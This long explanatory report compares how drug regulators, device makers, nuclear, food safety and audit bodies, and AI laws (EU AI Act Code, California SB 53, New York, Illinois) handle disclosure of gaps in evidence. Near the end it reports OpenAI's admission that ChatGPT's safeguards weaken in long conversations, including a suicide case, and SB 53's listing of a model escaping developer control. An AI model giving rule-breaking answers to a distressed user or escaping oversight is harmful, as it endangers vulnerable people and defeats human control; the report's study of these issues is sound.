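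Only 101 of the 330 plans (30.6%) listed any missing information. They listed 199 items in total, and 48 of those plans listed just one. Most items (62.8%) were gaps in the evidence about particular groups of patients, and 22.1% concerned long-term use. The rest concerned matters such as doses and interactions with other drugs.

The trials behind the other 229 plans probably left some important gaps. An earlier study that Kameyama and colleagues cite found that Japanese companies listed an average of 4.92 important identified risks and 2.72 potential risks per product, but only 0.65 items of missing information.

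Japanese plans also tend to contain fewer of these items than European ones, even though Kameyama and colleagues consider the Japanese criteria less strict. In Japan, a company can list a patient group simply because data are lacking. The researchers suggest that one reason for the lower number is a Japanese custom of considering only patients within the approved use. So a looser definition doesn't necessarily lead companies to disclose more.

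For each item, the researchers also checked whether the plan included additional pharmacovigilance and whether the gap appeared in the package insert, the Japanese label for doctors.

| Missing information | Items | Additional monitoring in the plan | In the package insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 199 | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| All patient groups | 125 | 64.0% | 73.6% |
| Liver disease | 24 | 58.3% | 79.2% |
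| Kidney disease | 23 | 56.5% | 95.7% |
| Children | 19 | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Pregnant women | 14 | 64.3% | 100% |
| Older patients | 12 | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Other racial or ethnic origins | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Long-term use | 44 | 84.1% | 13.6% |

### Does naming a gap get it filled?

In Japan, companies planned additional monitoring for 69.3% of the gaps in knowledge they listed, but for only 41.8% of the important potential risks in the same plans. Listing a gap seems more likely to lead to a study than listing a potential risk, but this may be because companies list so few gaps and choose ones they already intend to study.

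Older patients are the main exception, though the sample is small. Companies planned extra monitoring for only four of the 12 items about them, and older patients are often scarce in trials too. Kameyama and colleagues suggest that companies expect plenty of older people to take the drug anyway and rely on doctors to report any problems. These reports are a weak substitute for a study because doctors don't report every side effect, and nobody can calculate how common a side effect is without knowing how many older patients took the drug without trouble.

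The 69.3% counts monitoring that companies had written into their plans. Kameyama and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had started or finished it. The most common type was a use-results survey, in which a company collects records of patients who take the drug in ordinary care. These surveys often have no comparison group. Without one, a survey of the arthritis tablet could reveal a rare and striking reaction, but would be unlikely to show that heart attacks had become slightly more common.

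Researchers can sometimes answer such questions better with large databases of insurance claims, which can include patients on other treatments. Ishiguro and Nonaka (2025), in *Trends in the use of validated claims-based algorithms*, looked for database studies in all the Japanese plans published up to January 2023. Of the 68 questions they analysed, which companies meant to answer from claims data alone, only five concerned missing information. All five were about how patients used the drug, which claims records usually capture fairly well. Ishiguro and Nonaka could not examine how the studies turned out, because companies had completed few of them since Japan introduced such studies in 2018.

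Readers can also track how long a gap stays on the list. Kameyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Japanese plans by Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka, who found that many safety concerns were still listed up to eight years after approval. Some of these may be questions that nobody has answered, while others may be entries that a company could have removed years ago. The Janssen examples show the opposite problem, since an entry can be removed without anyone having learned anything.

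The FDA keeps a public database of the studies that it requires, or that companies agree to carry out, after approval. The database shows whether each study is pending, under way, delayed or finished. When an obligation ends, the agency marks it as "fulfilled" if the company has met it, or "released" if the agency no longer holds the company to it, for example because the study has become impractical. Readers can therefore distinguish a finished study from an abandoned one, although a finished study may still leave its question open if it was too small to settle it.

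Some Japanese researchers want companies to list only the items that need additional activities and to update the list as the work progresses. Kameyama and colleagues support this, partly because Japan is about to make the plans a legal duty and vague entries would create work without helping anybody. The change would make the plans easier to enforce, but on the 2023 figures it could also remove from them about 30% of the items listed as missing information, including eight of the 12 about older patients, unless companies added studies for them. For those eight, it would be better to require a study or to list the gap separately with a note that nobody plans to investigate it.

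### What a doctor can find out

Even if nobody fills a gap, a doctor who knows about it can choose another drug or watch the patient more closely. In Japan, few doctors use the risk management plans, and most rely on the package insert. Companies had included all 14 gaps about pregnant women in the inserts, but only six of the 44 about long-term use. A doctor who relies on the insert would therefore usually not learn that the company had listed long-term safety as an open question.

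The layout of the insert may explain part of this difference. The insert has a section of precautions for patients with particular backgrounds, where a company can easily mention pregnancy or kidney disease, but it may have no equally obvious place for a sentence about the fifth year of treatment. A company might also think that it has nothing useful to tell doctors until its study is complete. Even so, knowing that something is not yet known could help doctors with decisions such as how often to check on a patient or whether to stop the drug for a while.

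A companion study, *Important potential risks not reflected in Japanese drug labeling* (Kameyama, Ide and Maeda, 2026), examined suspected harms in the same 330 plans. Of 772 important potential risks, 134 (17.4%) did not appear in the package insert. The researchers relied on what companies had written in the plans, but they checked a random sample of 60 risks against the inserts and found one disagreement.

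Companies had left out 28.4% of the potential risks involving tumours, but only 2.3% of those involving blood vessels. Kameyama and colleagues think this is partly because cancers take a long time to appear, so few reports accumulate and companies see too little evidence for a warning. They advise caution about such comparisons because the numbers are small. Still, the difference is consistent with the figures for long-term use, and doctors seem least likely to read about the harms that would take longest to appear.

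If the insert listed every suspected risk, doctors would have to search through dozens of speculative warnings for the few that should affect a prescription, as Kameyama and colleagues point out. They would rather keep the plan available. Most Japanese plans end when the regulator re-examines the drug some years after approval, and the regulator then removes them from its website. Doctors then have no easy way to find a suspected cancer risk that is still unresolved and was never in the insert. The 2025 legal amendment may allow plans to continue for longer, but it doesn't specify what should happen to them at re-examination.

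European risk management plans last for as long as the drug is on the market. According to Pink Sheet's *EMA To Up Transparency On Drug Safety By Publishing Risk Management Plans*, they were among the documents that people most often asked EMA to release, and the agency decided to publish them in full for new medicines instead of only in summary.

Canada doesn't publish companies' risk management plans. Lexchin searched the public records for 381 new drugs that had a plan and were approved between July 2015 and May 2025. For 301 of them, Health Canada disclosed only that it had reviewed the plan and found it acceptable. The other entries were usually vague. For example, the agency mentioned continuing studies that would provide more information on the long-term safety of the breast cancer drug tucatinib, but gave no deadline for the company to deliver the results.

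## How do other regulated fields state the limits of their evidence?

Drug regulators often let doctors decide what a gap in the evidence means for a particular patient. In several other fields, rules set the consequences of such a gap. A medical device maker may lose permission to sell its device for some patients, a nuclear operator has to keep safety equipment in reserve, a food safety panel has to weaken its conclusion, and a financial auditor may have to decline to give an opinion.

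### Medical devices: patients outside the approved use

In April 2018, the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a specialist reading the image. According to the agency's announcement, a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites found that the program correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA also listed patients whom doctors should not screen with the program, including pregnant women and anyone who has had eye surgery or laser treatment. Diabetic eye disease can worsen quickly in pregnancy, and the maker had not designed the program to assess fast-moving disease. Clinics can use the list to decide which patients to send to a specialist instead.

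FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for makers of AI devices, recommends that the labelling describe "all known limitations", including some that are not serious enough to justify a formal warning. Its example is a device whose training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would want to know this when the device suggests that form as the diagnosis.

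FDA also wants makers to report performance separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, hospital and equipment, with a confidence interval for each result. If a maker doesn't know some of these characteristics, it should explain why and justify using the data anyway. Makers should also describe any differences between the version they tested and the version they sell, and assess whether those differences affect safety. A model card is optional, but the agency suggests using one to name patient groups that are poorly represented in the data.

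These are only draft recommendations, whereas the sentence about children on an American drug label is normally compulsory. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising them was among the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months.

Rules for devices built on generative AI are further off. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper in which the FDA sets no policy but considers assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with bench tests followed by confirmation in the clinic.

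### The agency's own sample sentence

The draft guidance includes a completed model card for a fictional device that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The fictional maker tested it on 25,000 patients from five American health systems, of whom 20% had the disease. The card lists as a limitation that only 10% of participants were under 40, "which may mean that the model's performance on that subgroup is not fully characterized".

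About 2,500 participants were therefore under 40, and if the disease was as common among them as in the whole sample, about 500 had it. That many cases is enough to estimate fairly precisely how often the device detects the disease in younger patients.

FDA's example card includes a caveat about a group of 2,500 people but not about Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who made up 0.3% of the sample, or 75 people. Perhaps 15 of them had the disease. The card gives a detection rate of 83.6% for this group. If the device had found 13 of 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98%. FDA says the example is fictitious and leaves blanks for the confidence intervals, which a real manufacturer should fill in. Even so, a company that copied the example might leave out a caveat about the smaller group.

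### What makers of cleared devices report

Several research teams have checked what the public can learn about AI devices on the American market. They worked mainly from the summaries on the FDA's website. The devices all predate the draft guidance, so the results show the situation the agency was trying to improve.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers all 903 devices listed up to August 2024. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9%) and said they had done none for 218. The summaries for the other 180 did not make clear whether a study had been done. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at the 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for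 FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023.

| Study | Devices | Information the researchers looked for | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | Demographic characteristics of participants | 4.5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 with a clinical study | Sex subgroups | 28.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 with a clinical study | Age subgroups | 23.2% |
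| Almarie and colleagues | 168 | Sex | 43.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 | Race or ethnicity | 15.5% |

The percentages vary widely, although the first two studies cover many of the same devices. The researchers used different definitions and denominators. For example, the 28.7% for sex falls to 16% as a share of all 903 devices. These figures are rough, but all of them are below half. Reporting shows signs of improvement, since Almarie and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 devices in which only 3.6% of makers reported race or ethnicity.

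The samples were often small too. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, fewer than half of the devices had a reported sample size, and the median reported size was 300 patients. If 10% of those 300 patients are under 40 and 20% of that group have the disease, the device can be tested for missed cases in only six young patients. Even if it finds all six cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share it misses is 39%.

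Reporting is thin partly because 97.1% of the 903 devices went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical study. The public summaries may also omit information that the maker gave the FDA. A hospital deciding whether to buy a device lacks the same information whether the study was never done or the summary left it out.

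Studies may also report who took part without discussing how the absence of some groups limits their findings. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers journal articles on AI for eye care, including 90 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Of these 90, 41 reported participants' race, but only four discussed limitations concerning race. The share that reported race rose from 11.1% in 2020 to 72.1% in 2021, then fell to 18.2% in 2022.

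Devices with missing evidence may also be more likely to fail, though the support for this link is weak. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose summaries did not make clear whether there was one. But makers recalled only 43 devices, and recalls were much more common for products that combined software with hardware. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that the recall rate was 39% higher when study information was missing, with a 95% interval from 16% lower to 252% higher.

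### Nuclear safety: allowing for accidents nobody has listed

Nuclear operators estimate the chance of a serious accident by listing events that could start one, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. They then work out which further failures would damage the reactor core and add up the probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published NUREG-1855, its guidance on the uncertainties in these calculations, in 2009 and revised it in 2017. It divides them into three kinds:

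- **Parameter uncertainty** concerns the value of a number in the calculation. If a pump has failed to start twice in 1,000 attempts, its true failure rate may be somewhat above or below 0.2%, so analysts use a range.
- **Model uncertainty** concerns how to represent something that experts do not fully understand, such as how fast the seals on a coolant pump leak once they overheat. Analysts can repeat the calculation with each plausible model and see whether the decision changes.
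- **Completeness uncertainty** concerns causes of accidents that are missing from the calculation. Analysts may have left out fires because they had no fire model, or they may have missed a cause that nobody has thought of.

Analysts can often deal with an omission they know about. Suppose an operator wants to test a pump every three months instead of every month, and calculates that this would add 4 in 10 million to the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC generally treats an increase below 1 in a million as very small. The calculation leaves out fires, but by a deliberately pessimistic estimate they would add at most 3 in 10 million. The total of 7 in 10 million is still below 1 in a million, so the operator doesn't need a full fire model. If the pessimistic estimate were ten times higher, the operator would have to build that model, change the request so that fires no longer mattered,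 or justify a larger increase in risk.

Nobody can estimate the risk of an accident that nobody has imagined, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't accept a low calculated risk as sufficient grounds for changing a nuclear plant. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, the operator must also preserve defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that do not all depend on the same equipment. The operator must keep safety margins, for example by using pipes that can withstand much more pressure than anyone expects, and monitor the plant after the change.

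In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when he set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. The plant's designers had not properly considered such an accident, but it had enough spare capacity for operators to keep the core cool with pumps outside the emergency system. The government's first large study of reactor accident risks, then in draft, had covered fires only briefly.

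Spare capacity helps less when one event defeats several layers of protection at once. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment that distributed their power. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, but the actual wave was roughly 14 or 15 metres high. TEPCO staff had seen a trial calculation in 2008 that gave a height of over 15 metres, but managers asked for more study and did not strengthen the defences in time. The company knew about this gap in its defences, so it should have estimated the consequences or built protection against them.

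### Food safety: a conclusion with conditions

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food. Its scientific committee's 2018 guidance requires assessors to identify the uncertainties in an assessment and quantify the combined effect of as many of them as possible, using a probability or a range. They then list the uncertainties they could not quantify and state what they assumed about them. The conclusion holds only under these assumptions.

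Suppose a panel is assessing a new sweetener. The panel judges it 90–95% likely that fewer than one child in 100 will consume more than the safe amount. Nobody has studied whether baking turns the sweetener into something harmful, and the panel has no basis for estimating how likely that is. It should then write that the 90–95% applies on the assumption that baking creates no harmful substance, so readers can see that the figure does not establish the safety of baked foods.

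The assessors may not call the baking problem "unlikely" or "minor", because those words would imply a judgement of probability or size that the panel has said it cannot make. When a panel does have a probability, EFSA gives such words fixed meanings, with "very likely", for instance, meaning 90–95%. If the unquantified uncertainties are too serious for any useful conclusion, the panel should say the assessment is inconclusive.

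Titanium dioxide, a white colouring used in sweets and icing under the code E171, shows how much a stated gap in the evidence can matter. In 2016, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found no sign of danger to consumers but said it needed better studies on reproduction before it could set a safe daily intake. By 2021, its panel had new studies, including some on very small particles. The panel could not rule out that the particles damage DNA or identify a size above which they would be harmless. It also lacked a suitable study of whether the smallest particles cause cancer. Citing the many uncertainties, the panel concluded that it could no longer consider E171 safe. The EU banned it from food in 2022.

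Nobody had shown that the food colouring E171 had harmed a consumer. Regulators elsewhere examined much of the same evidence and came to a different decision. Health Canada, for example, reported in 2022 that it had found no conclusive evidence of a concern for human health, and continued to allow the colouring. However carefully regulators list the uncertainties, they still have to decide who should bear the risk while those uncertainties remain.

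The method also depends on the assessors' judgement. People who estimate probabilities are often too confident, and a panel can thoroughly quantify ten small uncertainties while misjudging the one that matters. The conditions can also get lost after publication, since a newspaper that reports the 90–95% figure for the sweetener may well leave out the sentence about baking.

### Auditing: a qualified opinion or none

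An auditor checks a company's accounts and normally gives an opinion that they present its finances fairly. International Standard on Auditing 705 covers cases where the auditor cannot give this opinion, such as when the accounts are wrong or the auditor could not get enough evidence to tell whether they are.

Suppose a furniture company appoints an auditor in March for accounts that ended the previous December. The auditor was not there to count the year-end stock, but may be able to count the stock in March and work backwards through sales and deliveries. If the records are too poor for that, the auditor has to judge how much the missing evidence could matter.

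| What the auditor found | Important but limited effect | Important and widespread effect |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| The evidence is insufficient | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer: no opinion |

If a missing stock count affects only the stock figure, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. The auditor writes that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects of the matter" and explains the missing count in a separate section. If the auditor knew that the stock figure was wrong, they would leave out "possible". The word distinguishes a limit on the evidence from a known error, and AI developers often list both under "limitations".

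If a fire destroyed most of a company's records, the auditor would disclaim an opinion, stating that it does "not express an opinion" on the accounts and explaining why it could not obtain enough evidence. If managers withhold the evidence, the auditor must ask them to stop and, if they refuse, raise the matter with the board. In a serious case, the auditor should resign if the law and the circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

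In November 2024, the head of Britain's National Audit Office disclaimed an opinion on the combined accounts of the UK public sector for the first time. He could not tell whether the totals were right because audits of local councils had fallen years behind, and only about a tenth of English local authorities had supplied audited figures for 2022–23.

To clear the backlog, the government set legal deadlines for the late audits. Auditors who could not finish in time issued disclaimers to hundreds of councils. A well-run council could get the same type of opinion as a badly run one because its auditor had run out of time. Readers had to read the explanation to learn anything about the council.

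A disclaimer may also have little effect if readers cannot take their money elsewhere. The US Department of Defense's auditors, working under American rules with the same categories, disclaimed an opinion every year from the first full audit in 2018 to 2024. Congress kept funding the department, although the audits gave officials a list of problems to fix.

It is more damaging when an auditor has too little evidence and doesn't say so. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean audit opinions for years. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had failed to ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and had relied instead on documents from the company and a trustee. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, but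 by then investors had relied on the earlier ones.

### What a stated gap costs

The cost of a gap falls on different people in each field, and this affects how willing they are to state it.

| Field | Main effect of a stated gap | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices | Excludes some patients from use, or only adds a note to the label | The maker, and patients who cannot use the device |
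| Nuclear safety | Requires a pessimistic estimate, a safety margin or a backup | The operator |
| Food safety | Makes the conclusion conditional or inconclusive | The producer, if officials then ban the product |
| Auditing | Qualifies the opinion or withholds it | The company, whose lenders may lose confidence |

Companies have a reason not to look for gaps in their evidence when finding one would hurt them. TEPCO would have had to pay for new defences if it had accepted the higher wave estimate, and a company that faces a qualified opinion will press its auditor to accept weaker evidence. Companies also have little reason to disclose anything specific if they face no penalty for leaving it out. Makers of AI devices could omit participants' age and sex from the public summary and still get clearance. A regulator who wants useful statements therefore has to make omission worse for the company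 than disclosure, for instance by refusing an application until the maker reports the age and sex of the people in its tests.

Of these remedies, only safety margins can protect people from a failure nobody has anticipated. The FDA could exclude pregnant women from the use of IDx-DR because doctors already knew that pregnancy might matter. At Browns Ferry, the extra pumps worked even though nobody had planned for a fire started by a candle.

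## What must AI developers disclose about gaps in their evidence?

AI developers in Europe and the United States are now legally required to report on safety, but few rules require them to disclose what their tests leave out. The European Union requires more disclosure than American states do, mostly in a document that developers send to regulators and need not publish in full. The American state laws require public reports on catastrophic risks, but don't require developers to state what their tests missed.

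### Instructions for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because of their purpose. A program that marks pupils' exams would count, but a chatbot that explains fractions to them probably would not. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions to deployers, the organisations that use it. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists what these instructions must contain.

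The provider must describe the system's "capabilities and limitations of performance". This includes the tested accuracy that deployers can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The provider must also warn of known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", it must report how well the system works for the specific groups it is meant for and give relevant information about the test data.

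Article 13 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require a company to say what it has not tested, whereas an American drug label normally has to say when evidence about children is missing. Suppose a company has tested its exam-marking program only on essays by native speakers. It has to disclose that the program marks other pupils less accurately if it knows this, but its duty is much less clear if it has never checked, because it has no result to report. A strict regulator could still argue that the problem was foreseeable, or that the instructions are incomplete without a description of the test essays.

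The EU has postponed the requirement to provide these instructions. Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 13*, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

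### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators. They must also give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An annex to the Act requires these providers to document their test results and how they look for limitations.

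The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in much more detail how a provider can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. A provider can comply in another way, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that it has obeyed the Act. But a provider that signs the Code must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

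| Subject | What the company reports | What it must add about gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | All relevant results, how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples from each | No explicit list of what it did not test |
| Use | How people use the model or are expected to use it | Uncertainties and assumptions about its use and the products built on it |
| Safeguards | Every safety measure and why it is adequate | The limitations of these measures |
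| Decision to release | Why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin | Foreseeable conditions under which this argument would fail |
| Outside evaluation | Any available reports by outside evaluators | If there were no such evaluators, why not |

The duty to say when the argument would fail is probably the most useful of these. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon because it fails at planning the laboratory work. The developer should say that the argument would no longer hold if the model could use software that plans experiments. If a customer later connects such software to the model, the developer has to update its report.

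The Code covers gaps in the tests themselves in less detail. It requires "external validity", meaning that test results should be a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Documenting how the test setting differs from the real world would amount to a good limitation statement, but the Code lists this only as an example of how a developer can demonstrate external validity.

When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, its safety margin must also account for possible errors in the assessment, including inadequate elicitation. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so the developer has to explain its choice and the AI Office has to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

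The Code's clearest instruction to disclose missing information applies to serious incidents. A company reporting one must give details such as the harm, the chain of events and the model's role, and must note in the report any it does not yet have. The Code could have applied the same rule to tests, so that a developer with no results for long conversations would have to say so.

### Outside evaluators and updates

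The Code requires both a company's own staff and independent evaluators to test a model. The company can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. It can search by, for example, holding a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must explain this in its report and treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model.

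Evaluators also need enough time and access to find problems. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company has to describe the access and resources it gave evaluators, so the AI Office can tell how thoroughly they could test the model before reporting no problems.

The AI Office should normally receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version. The interim version must contain the argument for release and the conditions under which that argument would fail. It can leave out the limitations of the safeguards and the uncertainties about use, so the public may be using the model before the AI Office learns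 of them.

A company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its safety argument has been seriously weakened. Reasons could include a serious incident or new research showing that a test poorly predicts real behaviour. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model already assessed. Each update explains what changed and why. This should help the AI Office see whether a gap disappeared from the report because somebody filled it or because the company stopped mentioning it.

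### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The Code requires the company to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the company can leave out commercially sensitive information or details that would weaken the safeguards if published.

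The Code does not specifically require the public summary to include uncertainties or the conditions under which the safety argument would fail. A company could therefore tell the AI Office that a rule-out claim depends on attackers not retraining the model, but publish the claim without this condition. Companies can choose to publish more, as Google DeepMind did with its long report on Gemini 4 Argon.

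### California's transparency reports

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its intended uses and supported languages. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all of this in a system card.

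If a homework assistant runs on one of these models, a headteacher in Lisbon can find out whether the model supports Portuguese, but the developer does not have to disclose whether it ran any safety tests in Portuguese.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law would therefore usually not require a developer to disclose that it has never tested how its chatbot affects a lonely teenager over a year.

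The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This could cover some omissions. If a developer wrote that its tests had ruled out help with biological weapons, knowing that they had used an obsolete version of the model, a court might well find the claim misleading. A case against the developer would be harder to win if it had made no broad claim and had said nothing about the version's age. The rule may therefore discourage exaggerated claims that tests have ruled out a risk, without making developers more specific about gaps in their evidence.

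Developers have to disclose more about information they withhold than about tests they didn't run. They may remove details for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can do so safely. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. A reader can therefore learn that a developer withheld a test result, but may never learn that it didn't run a test.

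### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's RAISE Act requires the same transparency reports as California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Depending on how far its powers extend, this office may be able to ask for more detail about gaps in evidence than the Act does.

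Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. *IL SB0315*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, lists familiar duties to publish transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments. Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the audits start in 2028, which leaves time to train auditors and develop methods.

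These auditors will check whether a developer complies with its obligations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This is different from checking whether its tests are good enough. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test for cyberattacks before every release, and uses weak tools to do it. An auditor might confirm that the developer kept its promise without learning that better tools would have produced a much worse result. The audit would be more informative if the auditor also reported which claims it could not check, as a financial auditor does in a qualified opinion.

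Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could make it harder for staff to hide a weak test from the company's directors. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and appointing an auditor does not by itself oblige a company to tell the public what its tests left out.

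### When a company omits a known gap

None of these regulators has to approve a report before a model goes on sale, but they can act later if they discover the omission. In Europe, the Commission can request information, gain access to a general-purpose model or order its recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the rules on these models. A company that followed the Code carelessly could still face such a fine, because its liability depends on whether it obeyed the Act.

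In California, only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the fuller reporting duties, with revenue just over $500 million. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a bill summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. MultiState notes that private citizens cannot sue under any of the three state laws. A customer harmed by an undisclosed gap would have to persuade the attorney general to act or find another law to sue under.

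It is too early to know whether regulators would treat a missing limitation statement as a breach or only as poor drafting. California's law has been in force only since January 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

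Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law is too weak. It says the state has no systematic way to check what companies report, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also objects that the law sets no minimum standard for safety work, so a company could publish a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". Even if the company found a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk.

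Illinois's audits partly answer the first objection. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes them as a shift away from relying only on what developers report about themselves. The lack of a minimum standard is a bigger problem for limitation statements. California requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so a developer that tests less also has less to report.

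There are also arguments for lighter requirements. Levi and colleagues describe the US state laws as an emerging patchwork, which could force companies to track different rules for the same model. In Europe, industry critics of the Code have argued that fixed six-monthly reports would take safety engineers away from research to write redundant documents. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York's governor also scaled back the requirements legislators had passed, after pressure from the technology industry.

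The objection is stronger for audits and outside testing, which cost money and can expose sensitive information, than for the public reports. California and New York ask for the same transparency report, so a developer should be able to write it once. Adding a few sentences on the languages, conversation lengths and model version it tested would take little extra work because its testers already know these details, though the company may see a bigger drawback in customers reading them.

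## What do AI reports say about long use and about users they did not test?

AI developers now publish tests of how their chatbots respond to people in distress, and OpenAI has begun to publish tests for users under 18. OpenAI warns that its scores are not failure rates for ordinary use. But it doesn't say how many messages the test conversations contained or which languages they were in. A parent or teacher would need both facts to judge whether the results apply to a particular child.

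### When safeguards weaken

On 26 August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI. He had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when somebody first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules after many messages over a long period. OpenAI did not say how many messages this took or how often it happened.

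A chatbot takes the whole conversation so far as its input for each reply. When it writes its fortieth reply, 79 earlier messages, including its own, can influence the answer. A test that stops after one exchange never gives the model a long conversation as input, however many times testers repeat it.

In October 2025, OpenAI added two kinds of conversation to its regular safety tests. One involves emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, and the other involves users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The company built both tests around cases its models were still handling badly.

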